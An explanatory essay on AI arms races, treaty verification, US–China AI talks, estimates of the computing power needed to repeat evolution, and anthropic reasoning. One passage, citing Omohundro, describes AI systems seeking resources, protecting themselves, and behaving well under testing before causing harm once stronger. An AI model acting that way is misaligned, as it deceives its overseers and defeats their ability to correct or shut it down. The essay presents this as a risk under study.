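It is harder to say whether even a large lead would let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. The leader would have to find and disable submarines, mobile launchers and command systems almost at once, because a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. An AI might design better sensors in weeks, but factories would still have to make them and navies deploy them. A cyberattack would need less manufacturing, but the attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real target and would have to be very confident that it would work the first time.

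Specialists disagree about whether AI that matches humans across the board would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers both possibilities. In the second case, a lead of a few months is worth much less, and the main danger comes from how widely the technology spreads.

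The United States also had a complete nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Shulman and Armstrong answered that keeping the monopoly would have meant sacrificing many lives and a great deal of resources, while a state far enough ahead in AI could keep its monopoly with much less sacrifice. That is plausible if the lead is as large as they supposed, but it isn't separate evidence that the lead would be that large.

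### Rivals who don't wait

A state that expects to lose everything in an AI race has a reason to act before the race ends. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that, because a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate the others, rivals would sabotage any project that came close. They would start with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, move to physical strikes on its data centres. The three called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

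If they are right, a short lead isn't decisive, because rivals would interfere with any attempt to use it. But the timing differs from nuclear deterrence. A state that suffers a nuclear attack can retaliate from its submarines, so it can wait until it is sure. Sabotage only works before an intelligence explosion, so the rival has to notice that one is coming. An explosion driven by software alone, the case that Forethought examined, might look from outside like a data centre's normal operation.

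A government that fears finding out too late may therefore attack on weak evidence, or attack a project that was never going to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy would work best if each side could see fairly clearly what the other was doing, and a treaty would need the same.

### When the research itself is dangerous

A nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly when somebody uses it. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI was different because developing it could cause a catastrophe.

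The Manhattan Project's scientists did consider one danger of this kind, that a nuclear test might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. In 1946, after the first tests, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller confirmed the result in a formal report. They found that the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than fusing nitrogen nuclei would release. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that a report written after the tests would have protected nobody if the answer had been different.

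They also concluded that we can learn little from the nuclear record about whether leaders would accept a serious risk of ending the world to get a decisive weapon. No political or military leader faced that choice, because the scientists believed the risk was tiny.

Shulman and Armstrong cited Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, who had argued that a wide variety of goals are easier to achieve with more resources and better defences against attack. An AI with almost any goal would then have a reason to gather resources and protect itself, even if nobody had designed it to. It might also behave well while it was weak and being tested, then cause great harm once it was stronger. Good test results are therefore much less reassuring than the calculation that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

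Shulman and Armstrong were fairly optimistic about what people could do without a race. Given plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort, they thought it very probable that developers could avoid the danger by abandoning the risky approaches. A race takes away the time. They described how competition would push developers towards less safe systems:

- More computing power lets AIs run faster or in more copies. Research then speeds up, but humans can no longer supervise it in detail.
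- An AI that makes decisions at that speed needs very general methods for making them, and people find general methods harder to predict and constrain.
- The states that are most optimistic about the risk, or care least about it, are the most likely to take the lead.

That last point holds even if most governments are sensible. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 20%, ten governments each estimate it with some error, and each will go ahead only if its own estimate is below 5%. One government that badly underestimates the risk is enough to endanger everybody, and improving the average estimate doesn't help much.

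A disaster would harm the whole world, but most of the gain would go to the winner. Shulman and Armstrong called this a collective action problem and promised a game-theoretic model of it. This is slightly too simple, because a state that caused human extinction would be destroyed too, unlike a factory that pollutes somebody else's river. If a government believed that the risk was high, it would have a selfish reason to hold back, provided its rival did the same.

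In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made the related argument that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to go to war to prevent it. A race also makes developers more likely to lose control of what they build. Even a government that succeeded would hold so much power that liberal democracy at home might not survive. (The 2011 abstract includes a similar worry, that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent and might lead to permanent totalitarianism.) Katzke and Futerman concluded that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint to racing but will race if it doubts the other, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

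Some invented numbers show what decides between the two. Let a state value winning alone at 100, shared and careful development at 60, a rival's victory at 0, and disaster at −100. Let p be the chance of disaster if anyone races, and give each side an even chance of winning if both do. The state's average payoffs are then:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −100p |
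| Race | 100 − 200p | 50 − 150p |

If p is 5%, racing yields 90 and holding back yields 60 when the rival holds back. When the rival races, racing yields 42.5 and holding back yields −5, so the state races in either case. If p is 30% and the rival holds back, racing yields 40 and holding back still yields 60, so the state would rather hold back too. With these numbers, the state prefers to hold back alongside its rival when p is above 20%.

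So whether Katzke and Futerman are right depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology is. Convincing them that it is more dangerous wouldn't be enough to end the race. At 30%, a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (5 against −30), although both would be far better off if both held back. Each needs a way to know that the other has stopped.

### Why a treaty is worth more and harder to get

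Shulman and Armstrong thought the case for an agreement was much stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies, so one more nuclear state isn't an overwhelming threat to everyone else. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a state endangers all the others just by developing AI capable of an intelligence explosion, either through an accident or through the military dominance that would follow.

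But unlike bombs, AI brings economic and humanitarian gains with each small advance, and these far outweigh the immediate drawbacks. Superhuman AI might transform health and wealth and help with other dangers such as climate change. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought that an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high risks in the near term. They had more hope for agreements that avoided a race, allowed development under strict safety rules, and shared the benefits among all the powers.

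Such an agreement would still need to be verified. A nuclear programme requires rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. AI research, they wrote, requires only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Verification would mean "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout the territory of every member state.

This part of the argument has aged worst. The most powerful AI systems of the 2020s are trained on very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that need huge amounts of electricity and cooling. A few companies design the most advanced chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. American export rules already restrict these chips somewhat as earlier governments restricted enriched uranium. An inspector looking for a frontier project in 2026 would start with the largest data centres rather than try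 to track every programmer in the country.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Because the methods overlap, anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Many of the technical methods don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined government, so a treaty signed today couldn't rely on them.

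Even a complete list of data centres would not show which of them were training forbidden systems. An inspector can measure the difference between weapons-grade uranium and reactor fuel, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a forbidden system. To tell which they are doing, the inspector has to see some of the work itself, and the host will worry about losing commercial and military secrets.

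Progress in algorithms is another difficulty. At the recent rate, the computing power needed to train a system of fixed ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A rule that applies only to the largest data centres would cover a given kind of system at first but miss it later. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites, until their task looked much more like the one Shulman and Armstrong described. A software intelligence explosion could make this happen much sooner.

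The export controls may also make verification harder in the long run. While China depends on foreign chips, outsiders have some idea of how many it has. If the controls push it to build its own complete chip industry, as Bessent says it is trying to do, outsiders will have to estimate the number from much worse evidence.

Verification is more feasible than the 2011 abstract suggested because training is currently concentrated in large data centres, but that may not last.

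### Punishing a violator

If a state breaks a nuclear agreement, others can punish it with sanctions or isolation. Shulman and Armstrong thought a state that broke an AI agreement by covertly starting an intelligence explosion could be strong enough to withstand punishment by the time others acted.

Nuclear negotiators face a milder version of this problem. They try to keep a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, longer than others need to detect the attempt and respond. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme aimed for a breakout time of about a year. An AI treaty would need the same margin, but its breakout time would run from the first violation until the violator no longer has to fear anyone. Frequent inspections and a credible threat could be enough if that takes a year or more, but no ordinary diplomatic process could keep up if it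 takes a few weeks. Enforcement therefore depends on how fast the intelligence explosion happens and how quickly research turns into usable weapons, both of which are uncertain.

Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that early AI systems might solve the problem. If the first advanced systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else, giving humanity a chance to "go slow" on later steps.

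This kind of arms control is strange because one state has to win the race first. The winner would have built its early systems when the pressure to cut corners on safety was greatest, and the arms control would depend on those systems being safe enough. Other states would also have to trust the winner with the power to shut down their research, even though a monopoly could become a permanent tyranny, according to the abstract.

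Expecting this outcome could also make the race worse. The economist James Miller contributed a passage from his book *Singularity Rising* to the discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. He argued that the first nation to create an obedient ultra-intelligent AI could instantly terminate its rivals' projects, and that rivals who knew this might go "full throttle" to win. They would race to get the power that would let a leader enforce safety, or to keep the leader from getting it. The proposal might still be better than an uncontrolled second stage, but announcing it in advance would probably frighten other governments into hurrying.

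### The United States and China in 2026

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, constrained only by money and physics. Since then the two governments have discussed AI at two summits.

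American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first one within their trade consultations, during the eighth round, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as a name for the whole field. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side, and they differ slightly. The Chinese text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and places the next exchange in November, while the American text has "by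 November".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that humans should always be involved. The Chinese version is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz observed in *O životě a smrti nesmí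 rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's account contains no specific limits on military systems. It also recalled that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding extends the 2024 agreement to a wider range of military operations.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do to count as involved. If a commander approves a list of targets drawn up by a machine, one government might count that as human involvement and the other might not.

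The incident channel comes closest to addressing Shulman and Armstrong's concerns, because it deals with accidents. It could help if one side lost control of a system and was willing to admit it. The military understanding covers how states use AI, which is the part of the problem most like nuclear weapons. None of the measures the two governments have announced limits how powerful a system either may build or lets either inspect the other's data centres.

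The talks haven't reached verification, so it hasn't been the obstacle so far. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). In the terms of the table above, he seems to think p is low. Shulman and Armstrong had expected this obstacle. They thought the benefits would be so attractive that governments would want very strong evidence of danger before accepting limits.

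The competition continues during the talks. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead, AsiaOne reported. He also said that the rivalry would not affect the agreement on military use. Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have yet to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

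## The cost of repeating evolution on computers

The arguments about abruptness and racing both assume that someone will eventually write the program for human-level AI. One popular argument for this is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning or understanding, so engineers can probably produce it too. In *How hard is artificial intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom asked how strong this argument is. They defined human-level AI as systems that match or exceed people in virtually every domain of interest.

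Moravec made the argument in 1976 by comparing intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and he thought naturally evolved intelligence should likewise give us "great confidence" that we could match it soon. Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, we can probably build human-level AI before long.

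### Two versions of the argument

Neither premise specifies how the engineers would do it. They might work out their own design, or copy evolution's method and run it faster. Shulman and Bostrom wrote a separate argument for each case.

The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution's success as evidence about how hard the task is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
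3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about genetic algorithms, which are programs that generate many candidate solutions, score each one with a test called a fitness function, and make altered copies of the best. The argument keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the other two with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection carried out in our past. If so, engineers could evolve human-level AI without first working out how intelligence works.

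Both arguments therefore depend on premise 2, which would be false if evolution succeeded on Earth only by extraordinary luck. The rest of this section assumes, for the sake of argument, that it didn't need such luck.

Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that premise 3 of the problem-difficulty argument depends on optimism about engineers, and that the evidence for this optimism must come from somewhere other than evolution. Someone optimistic enough wouldn't need the evidence from evolution, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution to solve.

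In his slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gave some reasons for the optimism. People made fire, supersonic aircraft and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. Evolution has huge populations and a great deal of time, but it can only try small random changes to what already exists. Engineers have less time and fewer resources, but they have theories and can plan ahead. If intelligent search is much faster, the difficulty evolution faced is an upper bound on ours. However, Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that human engineers lag far behind nature in self-repair, immune defence and growing a complex body from a single cell.

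The evolutionary-algorithms argument needs less faith in engineers, because anyone can try to calculate whether its computing premise is true.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first left out the parts of evolution that an engineer could skip. Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to reinvent the chemistry that powers living cells, which may have taken up a large part of all natural selection. The AI researcher Shane Legg had suggested that what matters for AI began with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Another researcher, Eric Baum, partly disagreed, because he thought the organisation of the genome, which is older, had made evolutionary search more effective. If he was right, starting with nervous systems leaves out some of the computation needed.

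Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than organisms. There are about 10^19 insects alive today and fewer than 10^10 humans, but the number of organisms is a poor measure of the work, because testing a candidate is usually the part of a genetic algorithm that takes the most computation. To find out how intelligent a simulated animal is, the computer has to simulate its brain developing, learning and thinking.

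A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000, a fruit fly about 100,000, and many smaller insects only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^5 neurons per insect, an estimate they considered high, and got 10^24 neurons for all insects together. They multiplied by ten to include birds, mammals, reptiles, small crustaceans and other animals, for a total of 10^25.

Humans hardly affect this total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons, or under 10^18 neurons altogether. More than 99.99999% of the simulated neurons would belong to other animals, mostly insects. These animals would be included because someone repeating evolution blindly can't know in advance which branch will lead to intelligence.

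Shulman and Bostrom then assumed a billion years of evolution and one year in which to simulate it. The simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than nature, so the computers must simulate the equivalent of 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons running at normal speed. The computing power needed for each neuron depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes.

The table uses their figures for each level of detail. The last column assumes their tenfold gain every 6.7 years, starting from the 10^16 FLOPS of Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when they were writing.

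| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to repeat evolution in a year | Years of hardware progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model of groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 | 120–130 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 140 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 160 |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 | 180–190 |

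### An error at the low end

Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one doesn't. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOPS, or one arithmetical operation about every seventeen minutes. The least demanding models they mention need at least 1 FLOPS per neuron, which would make the lower figure 10^34.

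The figure of 10^31 is in the copy on Bostrom's website that carries the journal's volume and page numbers. Bostrom repeated it two years later in *Superintelligence*, with the same inputs and a newer Chinese supercomputer for comparison. Neither text includes another assumption that would explain the figure. The saving for high-level models, up to a factor of 1,000, may have been counted twice.

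The mistake makes Shulman and Bostrom's case look slightly weaker than it is. They said that even a century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap. At 6.7 years per tenfold gain, a century provides almost fifteen orders of magnitude, and the published low-end figure of 10^31 is exactly fifteen above the K computer, so their statement is only just true at that end. With 10^34, closing the gap would take about 120 years. They thought that buying more hardware, using specialised chips or running the simulation for longer could contribute only a few more orders of magnitude.

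### What an engineer could save

Nobody would need to copy evolution so faithfully. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and intelligence often isn't worth the extra energy and slower growth it requires. In a very deadly environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection goes into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal.

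An engineer could select for intelligence directly. The tests could get harder in small steps, so that each improvement earned a reward, and the engineer could notice when the search was stuck and change its settings. In the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a reader added that an artificial search can discard most of its candidates and doesn't need them to be good at reproducing. In nature, a brilliant animal that breeds badly leaves few or no descendants.

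Shulman and Bostrom also thought it plausible that a program could measure a candidate's competence with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate the candidate's brain from birth to death.

Shulman and Bostrom gave similar reasons for leaving bodies and surroundings out of the estimate. AI programs already learned in abstract worlds such as mathematics and simple games. A sceptic might reply that general intelligence evolves only in something like the real world, which a programmer would have to simulate. Simulating every particle would take far too much computing power. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, so repeating the important steps might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that copying nature as closely as possible would give the best environment for evolving intelligence, since an artificial world could reward abstract reasoning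 instead of the fast reflexes that nature often rewards.

Each of these savings could be large, but nobody could measure them because nobody had evolved a general intelligence artificially. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the savings together could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know".

On the corrected range, the three guessed savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude leave about 90 to 150 years, about 50 to 120 years, and at most 20 years of hardware progress beyond the K computer. At the low end of the range, a saving of 25 orders would cut the requirement to 10^9 FLOPS, which a desktop computer could manage around 2000. Researchers have run genetic algorithms on far more powerful machines without getting anything like general intelligence, so either that combination of estimates is wrong or nobody has found the efficient way to do it.

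Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be big enough for the evolutionary-algorithms argument to succeed. This conclusion is a little stronger than their estimate supports. If the savings could be anything from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude, the calculation can't show that the argument fails, only that it remains unproven. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom more accurately called the result "disappointingly indeterminate".

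In the same 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Shulman and Bostrom had thanked for comments on the paper, guessed that a successful program to repeat evolution might be worth around $500 billion. That would be enough to run about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, providing 10^20 FLOPS in total. He rounded Bostrom's range to 10^30–10^40 and put the gap at 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, falling to between 5 and 15 after 35 years. With the corrected range, the gap in 2014 was 14 to 24. Another reader asked where the $500 billion came from, and objected that the estimate omitted the fitness function, which Bostrom had called the part that needs the most computation. The objection is only partly right, because the estimate includes simulating the neurons, which is most of the fitness test, but omits the animals' bodies and environment.

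Christiano thought that even a 10% chance of such a project becoming affordable within twenty years would be extremely interesting, partly because it could be so disruptive. To see why, suppose the savings reduced the search to 10^24 FLOPS for a year. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so the very simple neuron model could run one on 10^14 FLOPS. The project would end with enough computing power to run ten billion copies of the result, an enormous hardware overhang.

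### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, Cotra treated computing power as the key bottleneck in AI progress, so she asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone would be able to afford it.

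Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed part of the report for a mentorship programme in 2023, counted six biological frameworks for estimating that amount. One of them, the evolution anchor, is based on the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over all of evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, passed between the first animals with neurons and humans, and multiplied this by about 10^25 FLOPS to get 10^41 FLOP.

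Shulman and Bostrom's range is in FLOPS, which measures speed, and Cotra's figure is in FLOP, which measures total work, so comparing them requires a conversion. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOPS for one year is about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is about a third of the low end of that range.

The two estimates are this close partly because two differences between them happen to cancel out. Cotra assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with a nervous system that did as much computing as a nematode's, or 10^4 FLOPS. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so this implies about thirty times fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom assumed, each needing about thirty times as much computing as in their least demanding model.

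Cotra allowed for savings of about five orders of magnitude from better algorithms, the smallest of the three possibilities Shulman and Bostrom had mentioned. This reduced her central estimate from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to 10^36 by 2100.

Even so, the evolution anchor was the slowest of her six. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an online analysis, it gave a 50% chance that someone could afford the necessary computation only by around 2090, and the probability then stayed at 50%. Each of the other anchors reached 50% by 2060, and all six together reached it by about 2052.

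Cotra used it as an upper bound, reasoning that if a process as wasteful as natural selection could produce intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, a better process shouldn't need more. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that she had counted only the neurons' computation, when a programmer would also have to simulate the complicated world in which the animals lived. He didn't know how much this would add, but thought it could be many orders of magnitude. Estimates for simulating the whole Earth include about 10^45 FLOP from a method based on thermodynamics and 10^60 for tracking its molecules.

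Shulman and Bostrom had already said that an artificial world would probably do better than a copy of nature. This is a reasonable guess about how to evolve intelligence with the least computing, but it isn't enough for an upper bound, which has to include the computing needed to simulate an environment that is known to work. The only known example is Earth. A reader in the online discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”* argued that Cotra could reasonably ignore the environment when estimating the computing needed for ordinary AI training, because storing text or simulating an Atari game takes very few resources, but that this is much harder to justify for evolution. The reader thought that neither side had argued in enough detail to settle the question. Making progress would require working out how crude a simulated world could be and still produce intelligent life, and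 then how much computing it would need.

### What other training methods show

Today's training runs use far less computation than these totals. A hundred thousand AI chips, each doing about 10^15 useful operations per second, provide 10^20 FLOPS. Over four months, or about 10^7 seconds, they perform 10^27 FLOP. Companies seldom publish the figure, but the largest runs of 2026 are probably within a factor of ten or so of this. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is fourteen orders of magnitude higher. Comparing her total with the chips' speed per second, instead of with the total for the whole run, would wrongly put the gap at twenty-one orders of magnitude.

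But AI companies train their systems mostly by gradient descent, not by imitating natural selection. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of the system's adjustable numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts all of them at once. Natural selection depends only on which animals leave descendants, so it gets far less information from each trial and needs much more computation. Gradient descent isn't a genetic algorithm, but it provides the general kind of saving that Shulman and Bostrom expected from clever search.

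The results have made the evolutionary-algorithms argument less important. Companies have built systems that write software and answer questions in most academic subjects, using a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used, so that argument's failure is no reason to expect AI to take a century. The results also support the third premise of the problem-difficulty argument, that engineers wouldn't find the task extremely difficult. But this support comes from what engineers have achieved, and Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that people with enough confidence in engineers don't need the evolutionary argument.

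The fourteen orders of magnitude do not measure how wasteful evolution was, because language models learn from text written by people whose brains evolution had already produced. The simulation that Shulman and Bostrom described would have to begin with the simplest nervous systems. A better comparison might be AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play chess and Go at a superhuman level entirely through games against itself. Its success supports the idea that an artificial world that takes little computing power to simulate can be enough to develop a skill. However, board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and nobody knows how to write such a simple test for general intelligence.

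We also can't infer from the success of gradient descent whether evolution was lucky. Even if intelligence arose on Earth by a one-in-a-trillion accident, humans could still have written billions of pages of text and trained a machine on them.

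## What our own existence can show about the difficulty of intelligence

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck. Human intelligence evolved on Earth, as flight and echolocation did, but this is weaker evidence that intelligence isn't terribly hard to evolve than it first appears. People could live on a planet without echolocation and notice that it was missing, but nobody could notice the absence of intelligent life on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence we can collect depends on there being someone to collect it.

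Shulman and Bostrom described two scenarios to show how much this could hide. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, there is no smooth path, workable designs are very rare, and evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. A universe like that is almost empty, but its few civilisations still find that evolution produced their ancestors, just as civilisations do in the Non-hard Intelligence scenario.

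The objection works only if the universe is infinite, or at least large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere despite the odds, as some cosmological theories imply. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars. If there were no others, Hard Intelligence would almost certainly mean that nobody existed, and our existence would be overwhelming evidence against it. Less extreme odds don't require a larger universe. If intelligence evolves around one star in 10^20, the observable universe could contain thousands of civilisations, each with a history that makes intelligence look easier to evolve than it is.

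The difference matters for AI. If evolution needed that kind of luck, a programmer who copied its methods would have to simulate a vast number of planets to be confident of producing intelligence, and the estimates of the computing power needed would grow by the same factor.

### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom used a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss to compare the two leading answers. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, one in each of rooms 1 to 1000. Everyone knows these rules. You then find that your room number is 10 or lower, and you have to judge which way the coin landed.

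One answer uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which the physicist Brandon Carter pioneered and Bostrom developed. You reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself in. Before you know your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Your room number is therefore a hundred times more probable if the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads rises to 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101.

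The other answer adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), on which your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers. You multiply the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of people in it whose situation you couldn't distinguish from your own, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Before you know anything about your room number, there are a thousand such people if the coin landed tails and ten if it landed heads, so tails is a hundred times as likely. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, ten people match your situation either way, so heads and tails are equally likely.

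| | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Both rows are strange, because under SSA reading a number on a door makes you almost certain how a fair coin landed, and under SIA your existence alone is enough to make you almost certain.

SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people in rooms 1 to 10, your room number is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The choice makes no difference under SIA. A wider reference class contains more observers, which raises the probability of the world they live in, but you become a smaller share of the class, and the two effects cancel exactly.

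### What SIA implies about evolution

Under SIA, selection effects barely weaken the evolutionary argument. Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us, so SIA raises its odds by that factor. Even if the biological evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, Non-hard Intelligence would still be ahead by a factor of 10^976. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard in this sense.

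SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, which includes living on a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, there would be more civilisations but fewer with a history like ours. SIA therefore favours a middling difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but typically takes several billion years.

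We also see no aliens. Hanson's "Great Filter" is whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that spread visibly through space. It could lie before intelligence, so that intelligent life rarely evolves, or after it, because space travel is impossible or civilisations destroy themselves first. There are many more observers like us if it lies after, so even someone who initially gave a late filter a 0.1% chance should come to prefer it once they apply SIA. A late filter would be bad for our future, but it supports the evolutionary argument. But Katja Grace argued in 2010 that advanced AI should be better than people at crossing space, so if the filter lies ahead of us, the absence of visible aliens is some evidence that nobody builds AI that powerful.

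Bostrom's simulation argument raises the possibility that advanced civilisations run computer simulations of people like us, in numbers far exceeding the original biological population. Under SIA, even a small initial probability that we are in such a simulation grows to near certainty. The number of observers then depends mainly on how much of the universe's computing resources civilisations claim. Once civilisations are common enough to use most of those resources, making intelligence easier adds hardly any more observers. So intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as 1 in 10^1000. Advanced AI would also make it easier to create large populations of simulated people, so this reasoning also favours advanced AI being feasible.

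### What each assumption costs

It's worrying that SIA settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that if you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) made a similar objection in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. Someone could propose that every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes", and the theory would be hard to refute under SIA because the number of observers would outweigh its implausibility. SIA would also count against any scientific result that implied fewer observers.

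SSA has problems of its own. It doesn't specify the reference class, and some choices lead to the Doomsday Argument. In that argument, birth order takes the place of the rooms, and your place near the beginning is evidence that not many people will come after you. Several philosophers proposed SIA as a way out, since its preference for large populations cancels that inference. Shulman mentioned another motive for SIA in his slides, collective betting. If everybody in the rooms bets on tails at even odds, a thousand people win when the coin lands tails and only ten lose when it lands heads.

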